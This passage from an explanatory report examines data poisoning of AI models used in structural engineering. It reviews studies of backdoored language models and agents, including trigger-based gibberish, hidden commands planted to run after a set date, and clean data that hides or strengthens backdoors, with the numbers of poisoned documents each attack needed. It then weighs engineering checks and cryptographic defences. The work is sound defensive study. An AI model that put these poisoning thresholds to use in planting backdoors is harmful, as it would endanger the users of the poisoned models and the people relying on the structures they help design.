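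The bound is simple arithmetic and does not depend on the experiment. The figure of 48 labels comes from one small network and one dataset, so it is a poor guide to how many an attacker would need elsewhere. Dahme proposes signing the data files cryptographically at each stage so that later changes to the labels can be detected.

### 250 documents in a language model's training data

Earlier work on poisoning the initial training text of language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. For a large model, even 0.1 per cent could mean more than 150,000 documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

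The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. The intended backdoor would make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

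The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked about equally well at every model size with 250, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for a 13-billion-parameter one.

Souly and colleagues then taught an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

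They also continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more model updates. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. Clean training also made users less likely to discover the backdoor by accident. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched language at phrases that only resembled the trigger. It soon stopped doing so, while its response to the real trigger faded much more slowly.

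In a further test, the backdoors from this first stage of training did not survive the later training that turns a text model into an assistant, but Souly and colleagues note that the test used relatively small models and only one kind of later training.

### When the number matters and when the share does

The bridge classifier with the faint tone helps to explain why a fixed number of poisoned recordings can be enough. Only the poisoned recordings contain the tone, so only they affect the weight that the classifier gives it. Adding a million clean recordings would not change that weight.

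Forged column tests work differently, because every genuine test reduces their effect on the fitted line. An attacker would need ten forged tests among a hundred genuine ones, the same share, to do as much damage as one forged test did among ten.

Like the column example, the truck attack had no trigger. Each correctly labelled truck clip counteracts the false labels, but the thousands of car clips contain little information about how trucks sound. The relevant figure is therefore the 26 per cent of truck clips that were poisoned, not the 0.5 per cent of the whole dataset.

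The percentage is also the natural measure for attacks that aim to make a language model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with different shares of corrupted material and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality followed an approximate power law,

loss ≈ C·εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a vary with the model's size and the length of its training. Halder and colleagues used larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies do, because they wanted to measure overall damage.

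### Later tests of the threshold

Researchers have since looked for the minimum number of poisoned records in other settings. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained a language model to recognise prompt injection on 546 examples, a dataset about as small as many structural ones. Lelle then added injection examples that carried a trigger phrase and the false label "benign".

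In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an AI agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, to add an attacker's hidden command once the date reached a chosen year. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also tried to make an agent run an attacker's command, but they poisoned only the text used in the first stage of training, so the backdoor had to survive several later stages on clean data.

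| Study | Backdoor | Poisoned examples that were too few | Poisoned examples that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle | False label after a trigger | 10 | 25 |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 100 | 250 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Hidden command after a date | Fewer than 750 | About 1,000 in many runs |
| Hu and colleagues | Command that survives later training | 2,500 (at most 1.4% success) | About 500,000 (up to 92.7% success) |

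In Lelle's experiment, adding 25 poisoned examples raised the attack success rate from 1.7 to 100 per cent but left accuracy on clean test examples at 95.7 per cent. Over three runs each, the success rate averaged 31 per cent with 15 poisoned examples and 73 per cent with 20. A larger model needed fewer, reaching 58 per cent with five.

Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs. The attack failed in every run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data. Near the threshold, success depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions had success rates from 23 to 99.7 per cent. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a larger clean dataset gives no protection, but they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold.

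*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had already warned against relying too heavily on the figure of 250 documents, because it came from a gibberish backdoor in models much smaller than the leading ones. In tests by Hu and colleagues, 250 documents never worked, which supports that caution. With half a million poisoned documents, or 0.1 per cent of the training text, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 92.7 per cent of tests when the trigger was one that occurs in ordinary file paths, but in only 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string of characters. A test counted as a success if the model ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

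Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger and the same poisoned share, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1 per cent at 600 million parameters to 51.9 per cent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent at 4 billion. Standard tests of ability did not reveal the poisoning. After the first stage of training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on these tests and the clean one 58.3 per cent.

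Training settings also affect whether poisoning succeeds. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compared pairs of models trained on the same 50 or 100 poisoned examples but with different learning rates, which control how far each update moves the parameters. All 16 successful attacks were on models trained at the higher rate.

None of these experiments used structural data, so they do not give a threshold for a damage classifier. In a small design dataset, even a few forged records are a large share of the data. For example, 25 forged rows added to a table of 105 structural columns would be almost a fifth of the total. The difference between number and share matters more for a monitoring archive with millions of recordings. The backdoor results suggest that a few hundred or a few thousand poisoned recordings might be enough, despite the archive's size.

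### Does adding clean data help?

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend adding clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them. They say this works only if the poisoned samples are few, and only during training.

Adding correct records helps against false records without a trigger if the new records resemble the ones under attack. More correctly labelled trucks would have weakened Dahme's attack, but more cars would have done little except reduce the proportion of trucks in the data. Similarly, an engineer worried about forged tests of slender columns needs more genuine tests of slender columns, which are expensive.

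The agencies suggest data augmentation, which creates slightly altered copies of existing records, as a cheaper source of data. If the owner has not found the poisoned records, augmentation will copy them too, and their share of the data will stay the same.

Most of the evidence suggests that adding clean data does little to prevent backdoors. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on the attack's success.

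Clean data can even help hide a backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues found that when at least half the examples were clean, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models ran the hidden command in no more than 2 per cent of cases where the trigger was absent. When most examples were poisoned, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit, and the others would have been easier to detect.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data made a backdoor stronger. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". The training set also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of those four digits, the classifier classified 9.8 per cent of them as "7". After they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0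 to 4 to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent.

In the poisoned images, the patch always appeared with a digit from 0 to 4, so the classifier could link the label "7" to either the patch or the digit. The clean images showed the same digits without the patch and with labels other than "7", which made the patch the better explanation. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the figure to 6.2 per cent.

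Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a simple formula for the strength of a backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 after adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples. In an experiment with the same numbers of examples, a language model's rate of answering in German after a trigger name rose from 0 to 72 per cent.

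As n grows, the last term in the formula shrinks towards zero, so L comes to depend only on p, the number of poisoned examples. This agrees with the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found, though Clarke and colleagues offer the formula only as a possible explanation. The formula also doesn't account for some of what they observed, including that very heavy dilution weakened the backdoor again and that large numbers of poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean data.

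Some of the clean data in a bridge archive could strengthen the attack. Suppose all the recordings with the attacker's tone come from one sensor. From years of clean recordings from the same sensor, the model would learn that the sensor alone does not mean "healthy", which could strengthen the link between the tone and that label. Nobody has tested this on vibration data.

The agencies do not recommend training a finished model further on clean data, and a test on a robot-control model suggests that they are right. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports that poisoning 1 per cent of the training data created a backdoor that worked in 86.4 per cent of trials. After 5,000 more training steps on clean data, it still worked in 73.4 per cent. Some of that drop was probably general deterioration, because the robot's success at its normal tasks also fell, from 95.2 to 90.2 per cent.

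## Why the harm can be severe in structures

A false prediction causes physical harm only if someone acts on it, either by building a member that is too weak or by leaving a damaged one in service. Investigators have documented both after honest mistakes that got past several people whose job was to catch them.

### From an overestimated capacity to an undersized member

Suppose a model overestimates the strength of one type of column. An engineer uses it to find the smallest column that will carry the load, and chooses one that is too small. The contractor builds it as drawn. For years nothing happens, because everyday loads are well below the design load. The weakness matters only when the owner adds weight, the steel corrodes or the column has to carry an unusually heavy load.

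The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis failed in much this way, with no AI involved. It fell into the Mississippi on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145. According to *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge*, a summary by the US transport accident investigator (NTSB), the designers had made some gusset plates too weak. These steel plates join the members of a truss. The design firm's quality control did not ensure that anyone had done the right calculations, and federal and state officials reviewed the design inadequately. Later modifications made the bridge much heavier. On the day it fell, contractors had also stacked equipment, sand and gravel on the deck. Engineers Ireland's *The I-35W highway bridge collapse* reports that correctly designed plates would have survived that load.

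### From a missed defect to a skipped repair

In the second chain, a monitoring model classifies a cracked member as sound, so the owner sends no inspector and the crack grows. The CEA-List backdoor, which shrank the estimated size of defects, was designed to cause this kind of error.

Human inspectors made a similar error on the Interstate 40 bridge between Arkansas and Tennessee. In May 2021 an inspection found that a crack had severed two plates of a main girder and spread across nearly half of a third. ENR's *Analysis Traces Mississippi River Bridge Beam Crack to Fabrication* (2021) reports that the crack was already visible in images from 2016, but inspectors did not report it in several annual inspections. The crack probably began with faulty weld repairs in the factory nearly 50 years earlier.

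The bridge did not collapse. It was closed from 11 May to 2 August, and the cost was $10 million, according to *National Roadshow Series* (Tudor, 2022), a presentation by the director of Arkansas's transport department.

### False alarms can lead to missed damage

A false alarm usually does far less harm than missed damage, because staff can inspect the structure, find nothing wrong and reopen it. When a model misses damage, nobody has a reason to inspect. In December 2025 an AI-generated image of a damaged railway bridge stopped trains in Britain for an hour and a half, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025). Nobody had poisoned a model in that case, but a false alarm from a monitoring system would have a similar effect.

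Frequent false alarms are more dangerous because people stop responding to them. Jian and colleagues set their alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores, so one normal recording in twenty would trigger a false alarm. At one recording an hour, that would be about 440 false alarms a year. Few owners would tolerate that many, and the easiest remedy is to raise the threshold.

*Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering* (Naser, 2026) describes an imaginary office building where sensors produce a daily index of the risk that a column will punch through the floor slab. Staff must call the engineer if the index passes 0.65 during a large event or while heavy equipment is in place. Weekend furniture moves keep setting off alerts, so the engineer raises the limit to 0.70 and tells the staff in an email that doesn't mention special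 events. Four months later, a conference brings in heavy displays and the index reaches 0.68. Because this is below the new limit, the staff don't call the engineer.

In Naser's story, the equipment leaves after eight hours and nothing breaks. An attacker could deliberately cause the same change by poisoning a detector so that it raises false alarms until the owner makes it less sensitive.

### What a 20 per cent error does to the chance of failure

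Engineers can express a structure's safety margin as a reliability index, β. If the load and the capacity are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), then

β = (μ_R − μ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

probability of failure = Φ(−β)

Here μ_R and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the capacity, and μ_S and σ_S are those of the load. Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. The index is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and a margin of zero, at which the load equals the capacity.

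In a hypothetical structure, the load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The model predicts a capacity with a mean of 200 and the same standard deviation. The reliability index is then 100 / 28.3 = 3.54, and the probability of failure is about 0.0002, or one in 4,900.

Suppose poisoning has made the model overstate capacity by 20 per cent, about as much as the single forged test did in the earlier regression example. The true mean is then 200 / 1.2 = 166.7 and the true standard deviation is 16.7. The index falls to 66.7 / 26.0 = 2.56, and the probability of failure rises about 26-fold, to about 0.005, or one in 190.

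| Model overstates capacity by | True mean capacity | Reliability index | Probability of failure | Compared with no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200.0 | 3.54 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| 10% | 181.8 | 3.03 | 0.0012 | 6 times |
| 20% | 166.7 | 2.56 | 0.0052 | 26 times |
| 30% | 153.8 | 2.13 | 0.016 | 81 times |

The risk rises so steeply because failure happens only in the tails of the two distributions, where a small shift makes a large difference. The exact multiples hold only for normal distributions, which real loads often do not follow.

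Underestimates elsewhere do not make up for this. If the model understated capacity by 20 per cent, the true mean would be 250 and the probability of failure would be about 1.4 in a million, but the owner would have paid for a quarter more strength than necessary. If half of the members were overrated by 20 per cent and half underrated by 20 per cent, the average error would be zero, but the average probability of failure would still be 13 times the intended one.

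A stricter safety target reduces the problem but does not remove it. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety's *Target Reliability* proposes an index of 4.2 for the most common design situation, or a failure probability of about one in 100,000 a year. In the example, reaching 4.2 would require a mean capacity of about 227, with the standard deviation kept at a tenth of the mean. If that capacity were overstated by 20 per cent, the true index would be 3.24. The member would be much safer than the one in the table, but about 45 times as likely to fail as its designer intended.

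### What sets structures apart

Design codes already allow for some error. Engineers multiply the expected loads by partial safety factors and reduce the assumed strengths. *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) explains that the safety factors cover natural variation in materials, dimensions and loads, as well as uncertainty in the calculation methods. They do not cover human error, to which many studies attribute 60 to 90 per cent of structural failures. The committee's targets have the same limit because they assume that quality assurance has already prevented gross errors.

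The margin still absorbs part of an error, whatever its cause. In the example, 99.5 per cent of the members overrated by 20 per cent would survive. But code writers choose safety factors to suit the usual scatter of unintentional errors, whereas an attacker can choose the size of the error and apply it to the type of member with the least margin.

A shared model also gives the same wrong answer to everyone who designs a similar member, whereas one engineer's misunderstanding affects only that engineer's projects. In 1,000 buildings, each with one critical member like the one in the example, the chance that at least one of these members fails is about 18 per cent without the error. With a 20 per cent overstatement in all of them, the chance is 99.5 per cent, and the expected number of failures rises from 0.2 to about 5.

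Engineering software can already spread errors in this way. CROSS, a British scheme for reporting safety concerns, published *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (2026), which describes a steel section with incorrect data in a program's database. Anyone who selected that section would have started from the same wrong values. A user can find such an error by comparing the entry with a manufacturer's table, but a capacity model has no single entry to check.

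Structures may also take decades to fail. The I-35W bridge was 40 years old when it collapsed. Champlain Towers South, a Florida apartment building completed in 1981, partly collapsed in June 2021 and killed 98 people. NIST (2026) found that the building's safety margins had been too narrow from the start, mainly because the design departed severely from the codes of the time and the builders departed from the drawings. Loads added later narrowed the margins further. NIST found no specific event that set off the collapse and concluded that long-term corrosion was most likely the final factor.

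When a design flaw surfaces decades later, the evidence of its cause may be gone. Investigators of the I-35W bridge collapse had still not found the designer's original calculations partway through their investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *I-35W bridge part designed too thin*. Investigating a poisoned design model in 2066 would require the version the engineer used and the data it was trained on, and few firms are likely to keep either for 40 years.

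Structures give engineers little feedback about a model's mistakes, whereas people who use a spam filter notice its mistakes within days. If 100 buildings each contained a member overrated by 20 per cent, there would be a 59 per cent chance that none of those members ever failed, so a good service record is weak evidence that the model was right. Damage detectors are also hard to check, because few owners have recordings of real damage to test them on.

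### Has poisoning caused a structural failure?

A single web search found no structural failures attributed to data poisoning, but it did not include a full reading of any incident database and could have missed an obscure case. The nearest result was the fake image of the British railway bridge. OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) records people putting false data and backdoors into large AI models. It lists harms such as misinformation and disrupted markets, but no structural failure.

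The lack of cases is limited evidence that the present risk is low, because few AI monitoring systems are in service and engineers designed nearly all existing structures without learned models. A future case might also be hard to recognise, because investigators would find an undersized member, as they do after an ordinary design error.

### The case that existing checks are enough

Many engineers would reply that they never build straight from a model's output. A false capacity estimate has to get past the designer, the checker and often a public authority. Even if it does, the structure may have reserve strength, and inspectors may notice the weakness before it causes a collapse. These people don't need to know anything about poisoning, because their checks can catch an error whatever its cause.

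ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), a study for American engineering firms, takes this view. It draws on interviews with 21 people, including engineers, public owners, software vendors, insurers and licensing officials. The interviewees consistently said that the licensed engineer remains responsible for the design and that engineering judgement is the main safeguard.

Engineers also have good ways to check the model's answer. They can calculate a column's strength from a design code or model it with finite elements, and neither method has to use the model's training data. In the reliability example, an accurate independent calculation would give a mean capacity of 167 where the model gives 200, and a competent checker should question the difference.

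Ren and colleagues review simulations of how much checking helps. The Eurocodes, Europe's structural design standards, distinguish self-checking, normal supervision and third-party checking. In one simulated beam design, adding normal supervision to self-checking reduced the probability of failure by a factor of about 2.4. In another set of simulations, two checks were usually enough to make a design as reliable as one without errors. These simulations concern honest mistakes, which nobody has tried to hide.

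If a weak member gets built anyway, the parts around it may take over its load. At Champlain Towers South, one connection between a column and the pool deck failed about three weeks before the collapse and another about one week before, but the surrounding slab kept the deck up. People saw a cracked planter, a jammed gate and worsening leaks during those weeks, so there was time to act. On the Interstate 40 bridge, an inspection eventually found the fracture before the girder gave way.

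Engineers also have a strong personal reason to check a model's results. Naser contrasts two engineers who use machine learning to design identical steel connections. The first supports the results with hand calculations and conservative limits, and records every reason for overriding the model. A court would judge this engineer by the normal standard of professional care. The second copies sizes from a vendor's web portal after a few spot checks, and could face strict liability for a defective product even after following the vendor's instructions carefully.

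Poor checking is a recurring theme in the more than 1,000 safety reports CROSS has published, but the Institution of Structural Engineers' *What we're learning from CROSS* states that the vast majority of structures are designed and built safely.

Together these safeguards make it unlikely that a crude error in a model would bring down a building. If three independent checkers each catch 80 per cent of errors, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, get past all three.

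### When the checks stop being independent

That multiplication is valid only if one checker's mistake does not make the next checker's mistake more likely. If, for one error in ten, all three checkers rely on the same false data and therefore all miss it, the share of errors that gets through rises from 0.8 to 10.7 per cent. Honest errors fall into that tenth by chance, but an attacker who knows what the checkers share can make every error one that all three will miss.

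In safety engineering, a common mode failure is an event that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Sharp, Hadley and Ashmore (2023) explain in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* why software is particularly prone to it and report that there is no preferred way to protect against it, even in civil aviation.

The Institution of Structural Engineers addresses part of the problem in its guidance on language models. For the two more demanding categories of check on British road bridges, the checker must be independent of the designer in people, process and tools. The designer has to record which language model they used, and the checker should not use the same model or any tool built on it. Many firms' in-house tools are renamed commercial models, so two products that look unrelated may have the same weaknesses.

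This rule would not stop poisoned data from reaching both sides by different routes. Two firms could train different models on the same published table of column tests, and a forged test in that table would skew both models' predictions in the same direction. A checker who saw the predictions agree would probably trust them more. Finite element analysis has the same weakness if the analyst takes the concrete strength from the file that the attacker altered.

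Comparison with a design code avoids this problem, but an engineer may still trust the model over the code. Developers promote learned models partly because they predict test results better than the codes do, as the jacketed-column model did. An engineer who gets 200 from the model and 167 from the code may therefore decide that the code is conservative, which is often true. A firm could require the lower value whenever the two disagree. The model could then never justify a weaker member than the code allows, but the firm would lose most of the savings it wanted from the model.

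The bridge cases show that separate checks can miss the same problem even when they share no software. At I-35W, the usual calculation of how much load the bridge could carry left out the gusset plates, and inspectors paid them little attention. Engineers Ireland reports that investigators concluded a calculation of this kind would probably have led the state to approve the stockpiled material. On the Interstate 40 bridge, the same person oversaw the inspections that missed the crack, and the department did not require a new lead inspector each year. Colleagues had raised concerns about the inspector's work, but managers did not act on them. Several annual inspections therefore gave much less protection than one would expect from their number.

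When one connection in a structure fails, the weakness that caused it may also leave its neighbours unable to take the extra load. At Champlain Towers South, the connections around the first two failures were also too weak to carry that load for long. If one poisoned model sized every connection in a floor, the neighbours of a failed connection would have the same shortfall in strength.

Good performance can also weaken checking. Dan Reynolds, who leads AI work at the engineering firm Walter P Moore, told the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) that when a model is right 98 per cent of the time, the other 2 per cent is harder to find. An engineer who has checked 50 of the model's answers and found them all correct has less reason to check the next one thoroughly, and a targeted attack takes advantage of this.

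The closest precedent for deliberate deception is a 2005 scandal in Japan, which also did not involve AI. An architect had falsified the earthquake calculations for apartment blocks and hotels. According to The Japan Times, by late November the government had found false data for 36 of the 201 buildings the architect had done calculations for. Fourteen of 20 apartment blocks had between 26 and 78 per cent of the required strength. These shortfalls were larger than the one in the reliability example, and three certification agencies and five local governments had missed them.

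The harm can be severe partly because checks can miss falsified data. The Japan Times' *Data scam on quake resistance shakes the nation* reports that the calculations for a ten-storey building could run to 200 or 300 pages, and that an official at one agency said it was impossible to check them all. Another agency called the falsification skilful and said its normal screening could not detect it.

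Experts later repeated the calculations for samples of other buildings. *Compliance with building standards*, by the Japanese government research institute NILIM, reports that only about 1 per cent were not earthquake resistant. However, about 24 per cent of one sample of 103 buildings and 13 per cent of another sample of 389 had calculation errors, mostly because the designer's model did not match the real building. Normal review had missed many honest errors as well as the false data, although most of the buildings with errors were still safe.

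Japan then introduced an extra review of structural calculations and began regularly recalculating samples. A reviewer who only reads the submitted calculations depends on the designer's numbers. Recalculating from the drawings, with material strengths taken from another source, can reveal a false capacity whether it came from a dishonest architect or a poisoned model.

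## Encryption, hashes and digital signatures

An engineer who recalculates a finished design can catch a false capacity, but only after the model has learned from false data. Before training starts, cryptographic tools can show whether anyone has changed the data since a particular person approved it, but not whether the data was true when it was approved.

### What each tool does

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Authenticated encryption adds a tag, a short code that the software calculates from the scrambled data and the key. When someone opens the file, the software recalculates the tag and rejects the file if the result differs from the original tag.

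A hash is a fingerprint that software computes from the data alone, without a key. Anyone can compute it again later to see whether the data have changed. SHA-256, a common method, always gives 256 bits, whether the input is a single failure load or ten years of vibration recordings.

To create a digital signature, the signer signs the hash of the data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

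| Tool | Keeps data secret | Reveals a change | Shows who approved the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption alone | Yes | Not reliably | No |
| Authenticated encryption | Yes | Yes | No, because everyone who shares the key can make a valid tag |
| Hash | No | Yes, unless the attacker can replace the hash too | No |
| Digital signature | No | Yes | Yes, as long as only the signer has the private key |

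Storing a hash in the same folder as the table of structural column tests it protects adds little security, because an intruder who edits the table can compute a new hash and overwrite the old one. The owner has to store the hash where the intruder cannot write, or sign it.

### Why encryption is a weak answer to poisoning

An attacker can sometimes change encrypted data without being able to read it. For example, a simplified cipher might add a secret digit to each digit of a number and ignore any carrying. With the secret digits 7, 2, 9 and 5, a failure load of 1400 kN becomes 8695. The attacker does not know the secret digits, but knows from a publication that the true load is 1400 kN. The attacker adds 5 to the second digit, which turns 8695 into 8195. When the owner subtracts the secret digits, the result is 1900 kN.

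Some real forms of encryption have the same weakness, with bits instead of decimal digits. Authenticated encryption removes it because the attacker cannot calculate the right tag for the altered number without the key.

Even when data is encrypted, many attackers would never have to deal with the encryption, because a database decrypts its records for anyone who logs in with the right permission. An intruder with an analyst's password can read the numbers and save a false one, which the database then encrypts and gives a valid authentication tag. Encryption also doesn't help when an inspector submits a false report, because the report is false before any software encrypts it.

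Encryption makes it harder for an attacker to study the data before choosing what to forge. But Jagielski and colleagues found that substitute data usually work about as well. Owners have other reasons to encrypt, such as keeping vandals from learning where a bridge is weakest.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies put encryption first in the summary of their May 2025 guidance but sixth in the detailed list, after provenance, hashes, signatures, trusted computers and access control. The detailed list's order suits defence against poisoning better, although the agencies do not say that either list is in order of importance. They also recommend the cipher AES-256 but do not tell owners to use an authenticated mode of it for stored data.

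### One fingerprint for a whole dataset

A team with 105 column tests can hash and sign the whole file. The owner of a large monitoring archive may also want to check single records, which a Merkle tree makes possible. Software hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until only one hash, the root, is left. The owner signs the root, and that one signature covers every record.

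Dahme, who poisoned the truck classifier described earlier, proposes a Merkle tree for training data. Each record has its own hash, called a leaf:

ℓ = SHA-256(id ∥ y ∥ h₁ ∥ h₂)

Here ∥ means "joined to", id is the record's identifier, y is its label, h₁ is the hash of the sound file and h₂ is the hash of the features calculated from it. The label has to be in the leaf because a label flip leaves both files unchanged. The identifier is useful because other files refer to it, such as the list that assigns records to the training or test set.

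SHA-256 is too long to calculate by hand, but a toy hash that keeps only the last two digits of each result works the same way. A leaf is the sum of the recording's number, its file's two-digit fingerprint, and 37 if the label is "damaged". Two hashes combine into three times the left one plus seven times the right one. In this example, four recordings have the file fingerprints 23, 58, 71 and 12, and only the second is labelled "damaged".

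| | Original labels | Recording 2 changed to "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 | 24 | 24 |
| Leaf 2 | 97 | 60 |
| Leaf 3 | 74 | 74 |
| Leaf 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Leaves 1 and 2 combined | 51 | 92 |
| Leaves 3 and 4 combined | 34 | 34 |
| Root | 91 | 14 |

Flipping the label changes its leaf, the hash above it and the root, which becomes 14. The owner signed the original root, 91, so the signature does not verify for the altered dataset.

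An attacker could easily defeat the toy hash by also altering the recording to give it the fingerprint 95, which would return leaf 2 to 97 and the root to 91. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody has published a practical way to find a second input that gives the same result as the first.

Suppose the owner wants to prove that recording 2 was in the signed dataset with the label "damaged". The owner hands over the recording, its label and two other hashes, 24 for leaf 1 and 34 for the other pair. The person checking calculates 97, then 51, then 91, and compares 91 with the signed root. Each time the dataset doubles, the proof needs one more hash. Thirteen hashes are enough for 8,192 records and 14 for 16,384, so proving that a record is among Dahme's roughly 9,600 takes up to 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. Forty years of hourly recordings from a bridge would be about 350,000 records,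 and a proof would take 19 hashes.

After a collapse, the owner could use such a proof to show investigators which label a recording carried when the model was trained on it, without handing over the whole archive. An owner who has kept an intact copy of the tree can also find an altered record quickly by following the mismatched hashes down from the root. An owner who has kept only the root can tell that something has changed, but not which record.

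### Signing every stage

Training uses every record, so checking only a few is not enough. In Dahme's design, the training program checks the root before it loads any data and stops if the root does not match. Each earlier stage also signs its output before the next stage uses it. On a bridge, the logger would sign each recording and the inspector would sign each label. The feature file, the list that divides the training and test sets, and the finished model would also be signed. If a check fails, the owner knows which two stages the change happened between.

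Dahme also suggests publishing the root in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but does not let anyone change old ones. Someone who steals a signing key next year could then sign a false dataset, but could not pass it off as this year's.

Dahme wrote software for the Merkle tree and reports that it aborts when it receives a poisoned label file. The design is sensible, but Dahme does not measure how much time the checks add or how often harmless changes would set them off, so the paper does not show how the design performs in daily use.

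Dahme's comparison of controls also wrongly lists a hash on the spectrogram files as a way to catch label flips. Dahme changed only the labels in that attack, so the hashes of the spectrograms would have stayed the same. To catch label flips, the owner needs a hash that includes the label.

Dahme's conclusion that cryptographic measures are the only reliable defences is a more serious problem, because the attackers Dahme considers include a compromised labelling company and a malicious insider. If the company relabels 48 trucks as cars and then signs the file, every later signature check will pass.

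Computed data is easier to verify than an inspector's judgement or a column's measured failure load, because an engineer can recompute it. The engineer can rerun the feature script on the signed recordings and compare the result with the stored features. Rerunning a few of a surrogate model's simulations from the original drawings could also expose a false material property. Two computers may round numbers differently, so the engineer should compare the values within a small tolerance and not just their hashes.

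### What the security agencies advise

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend many of the same measures. They advise organisations to sign the original version of a dataset, and whoever revises the data later to sign the revision. They also encourage using a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for who owns each key. When someone permanently crops or resizes an image, the database should store the result as a new entry with a note of the change.

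Certificates matter for downloaded models too. An impostor model such as PoisonGPT could carry a valid signature made with its maker's own key, so the user has to know whose signature to expect.

For datasets that consist of links, the compiler should attach a hash to each item, and users should discard any download that does not match. This check would block the expired-domain attack, but it would also reject harmless copies, such as a crack photograph that a website has recompressed. Hashes are less help with text crawled from the open web, because there is no approved original to compare it with. The agencies suggest trusting such material only if it appears on many different websites, or not using it if the organisation cannot check it properly.

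Under their strictest rule, the software should check the database's certificate just before training, every time a run opens the database. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes.

If a file fails its signature check, aborting retraining is usually the safe choice for a bridge monitoring system, because the previous model can keep running while engineers look for the cause. But an attacker who cannot forge a signature could still damage one file, as could a failing disk, and block retraining for weeks while drift makes the old model less accurate. The owner should decide in advance how long the old model may stay in service and what will replace it if the audit takes longer.

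The agencies recommend content credentials, which are cryptographically protected notes about a file's origin and edits, but warn that a user cannot tell from the notes alone whether the content is true.

### False data with a valid signature

The KYB staff who changed damper test results could have signed every false figure. The signatures would have protected those figures from later changes just as well as they protect true ones. They would also have recorded whose key approved each figure, which might have deterred some of the staff and would have helped investigators.

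The protection a signature gives depends on when someone signs. The table compares two systems. In one, the logger signs each recording, and in the other, an analyst signs the recording and its label together.

| Tampering | Logger signs | Analyst signs after labelling | Both sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone shakes the sensor | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A hijacked gateway changes the readings | Caught | Missed | Caught |
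| An inspector reports a damaged bridge as healthy | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| An intruder later flips the label in the archive | Missed | Caught | Caught |

Signing at the logger protects the recording for the longest time, but it requires storing a private key on the bridge. A secure chip can make the key hard to copy, but if someone feeds a false voltage into the logger, it will still sign the false reading. An attacker who gradually poisons a retraining system through a hijacked sensor could therefore supply months of correctly signed data.

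Design data have a similar gap. A testing machine could sign the failure load it measures, but that signature wouldn't protect the column's width and concrete strength, which a technician usually enters. The root hash would also still match if a contributor had left out the weakest columns before signing the table.

Attackers can also reuse old signed data. Someone who has last year's recordings of an undamaged bridge could send them again with their valid signatures. To prevent this, the logger must include the time and a running number in the data it signs, and the server must check both. An attacker could also replace the whole dataset with an earlier signed version, perhaps one from before engineers removed poisoned records. The training program must therefore check that the root is current as well as that its signature is valid.

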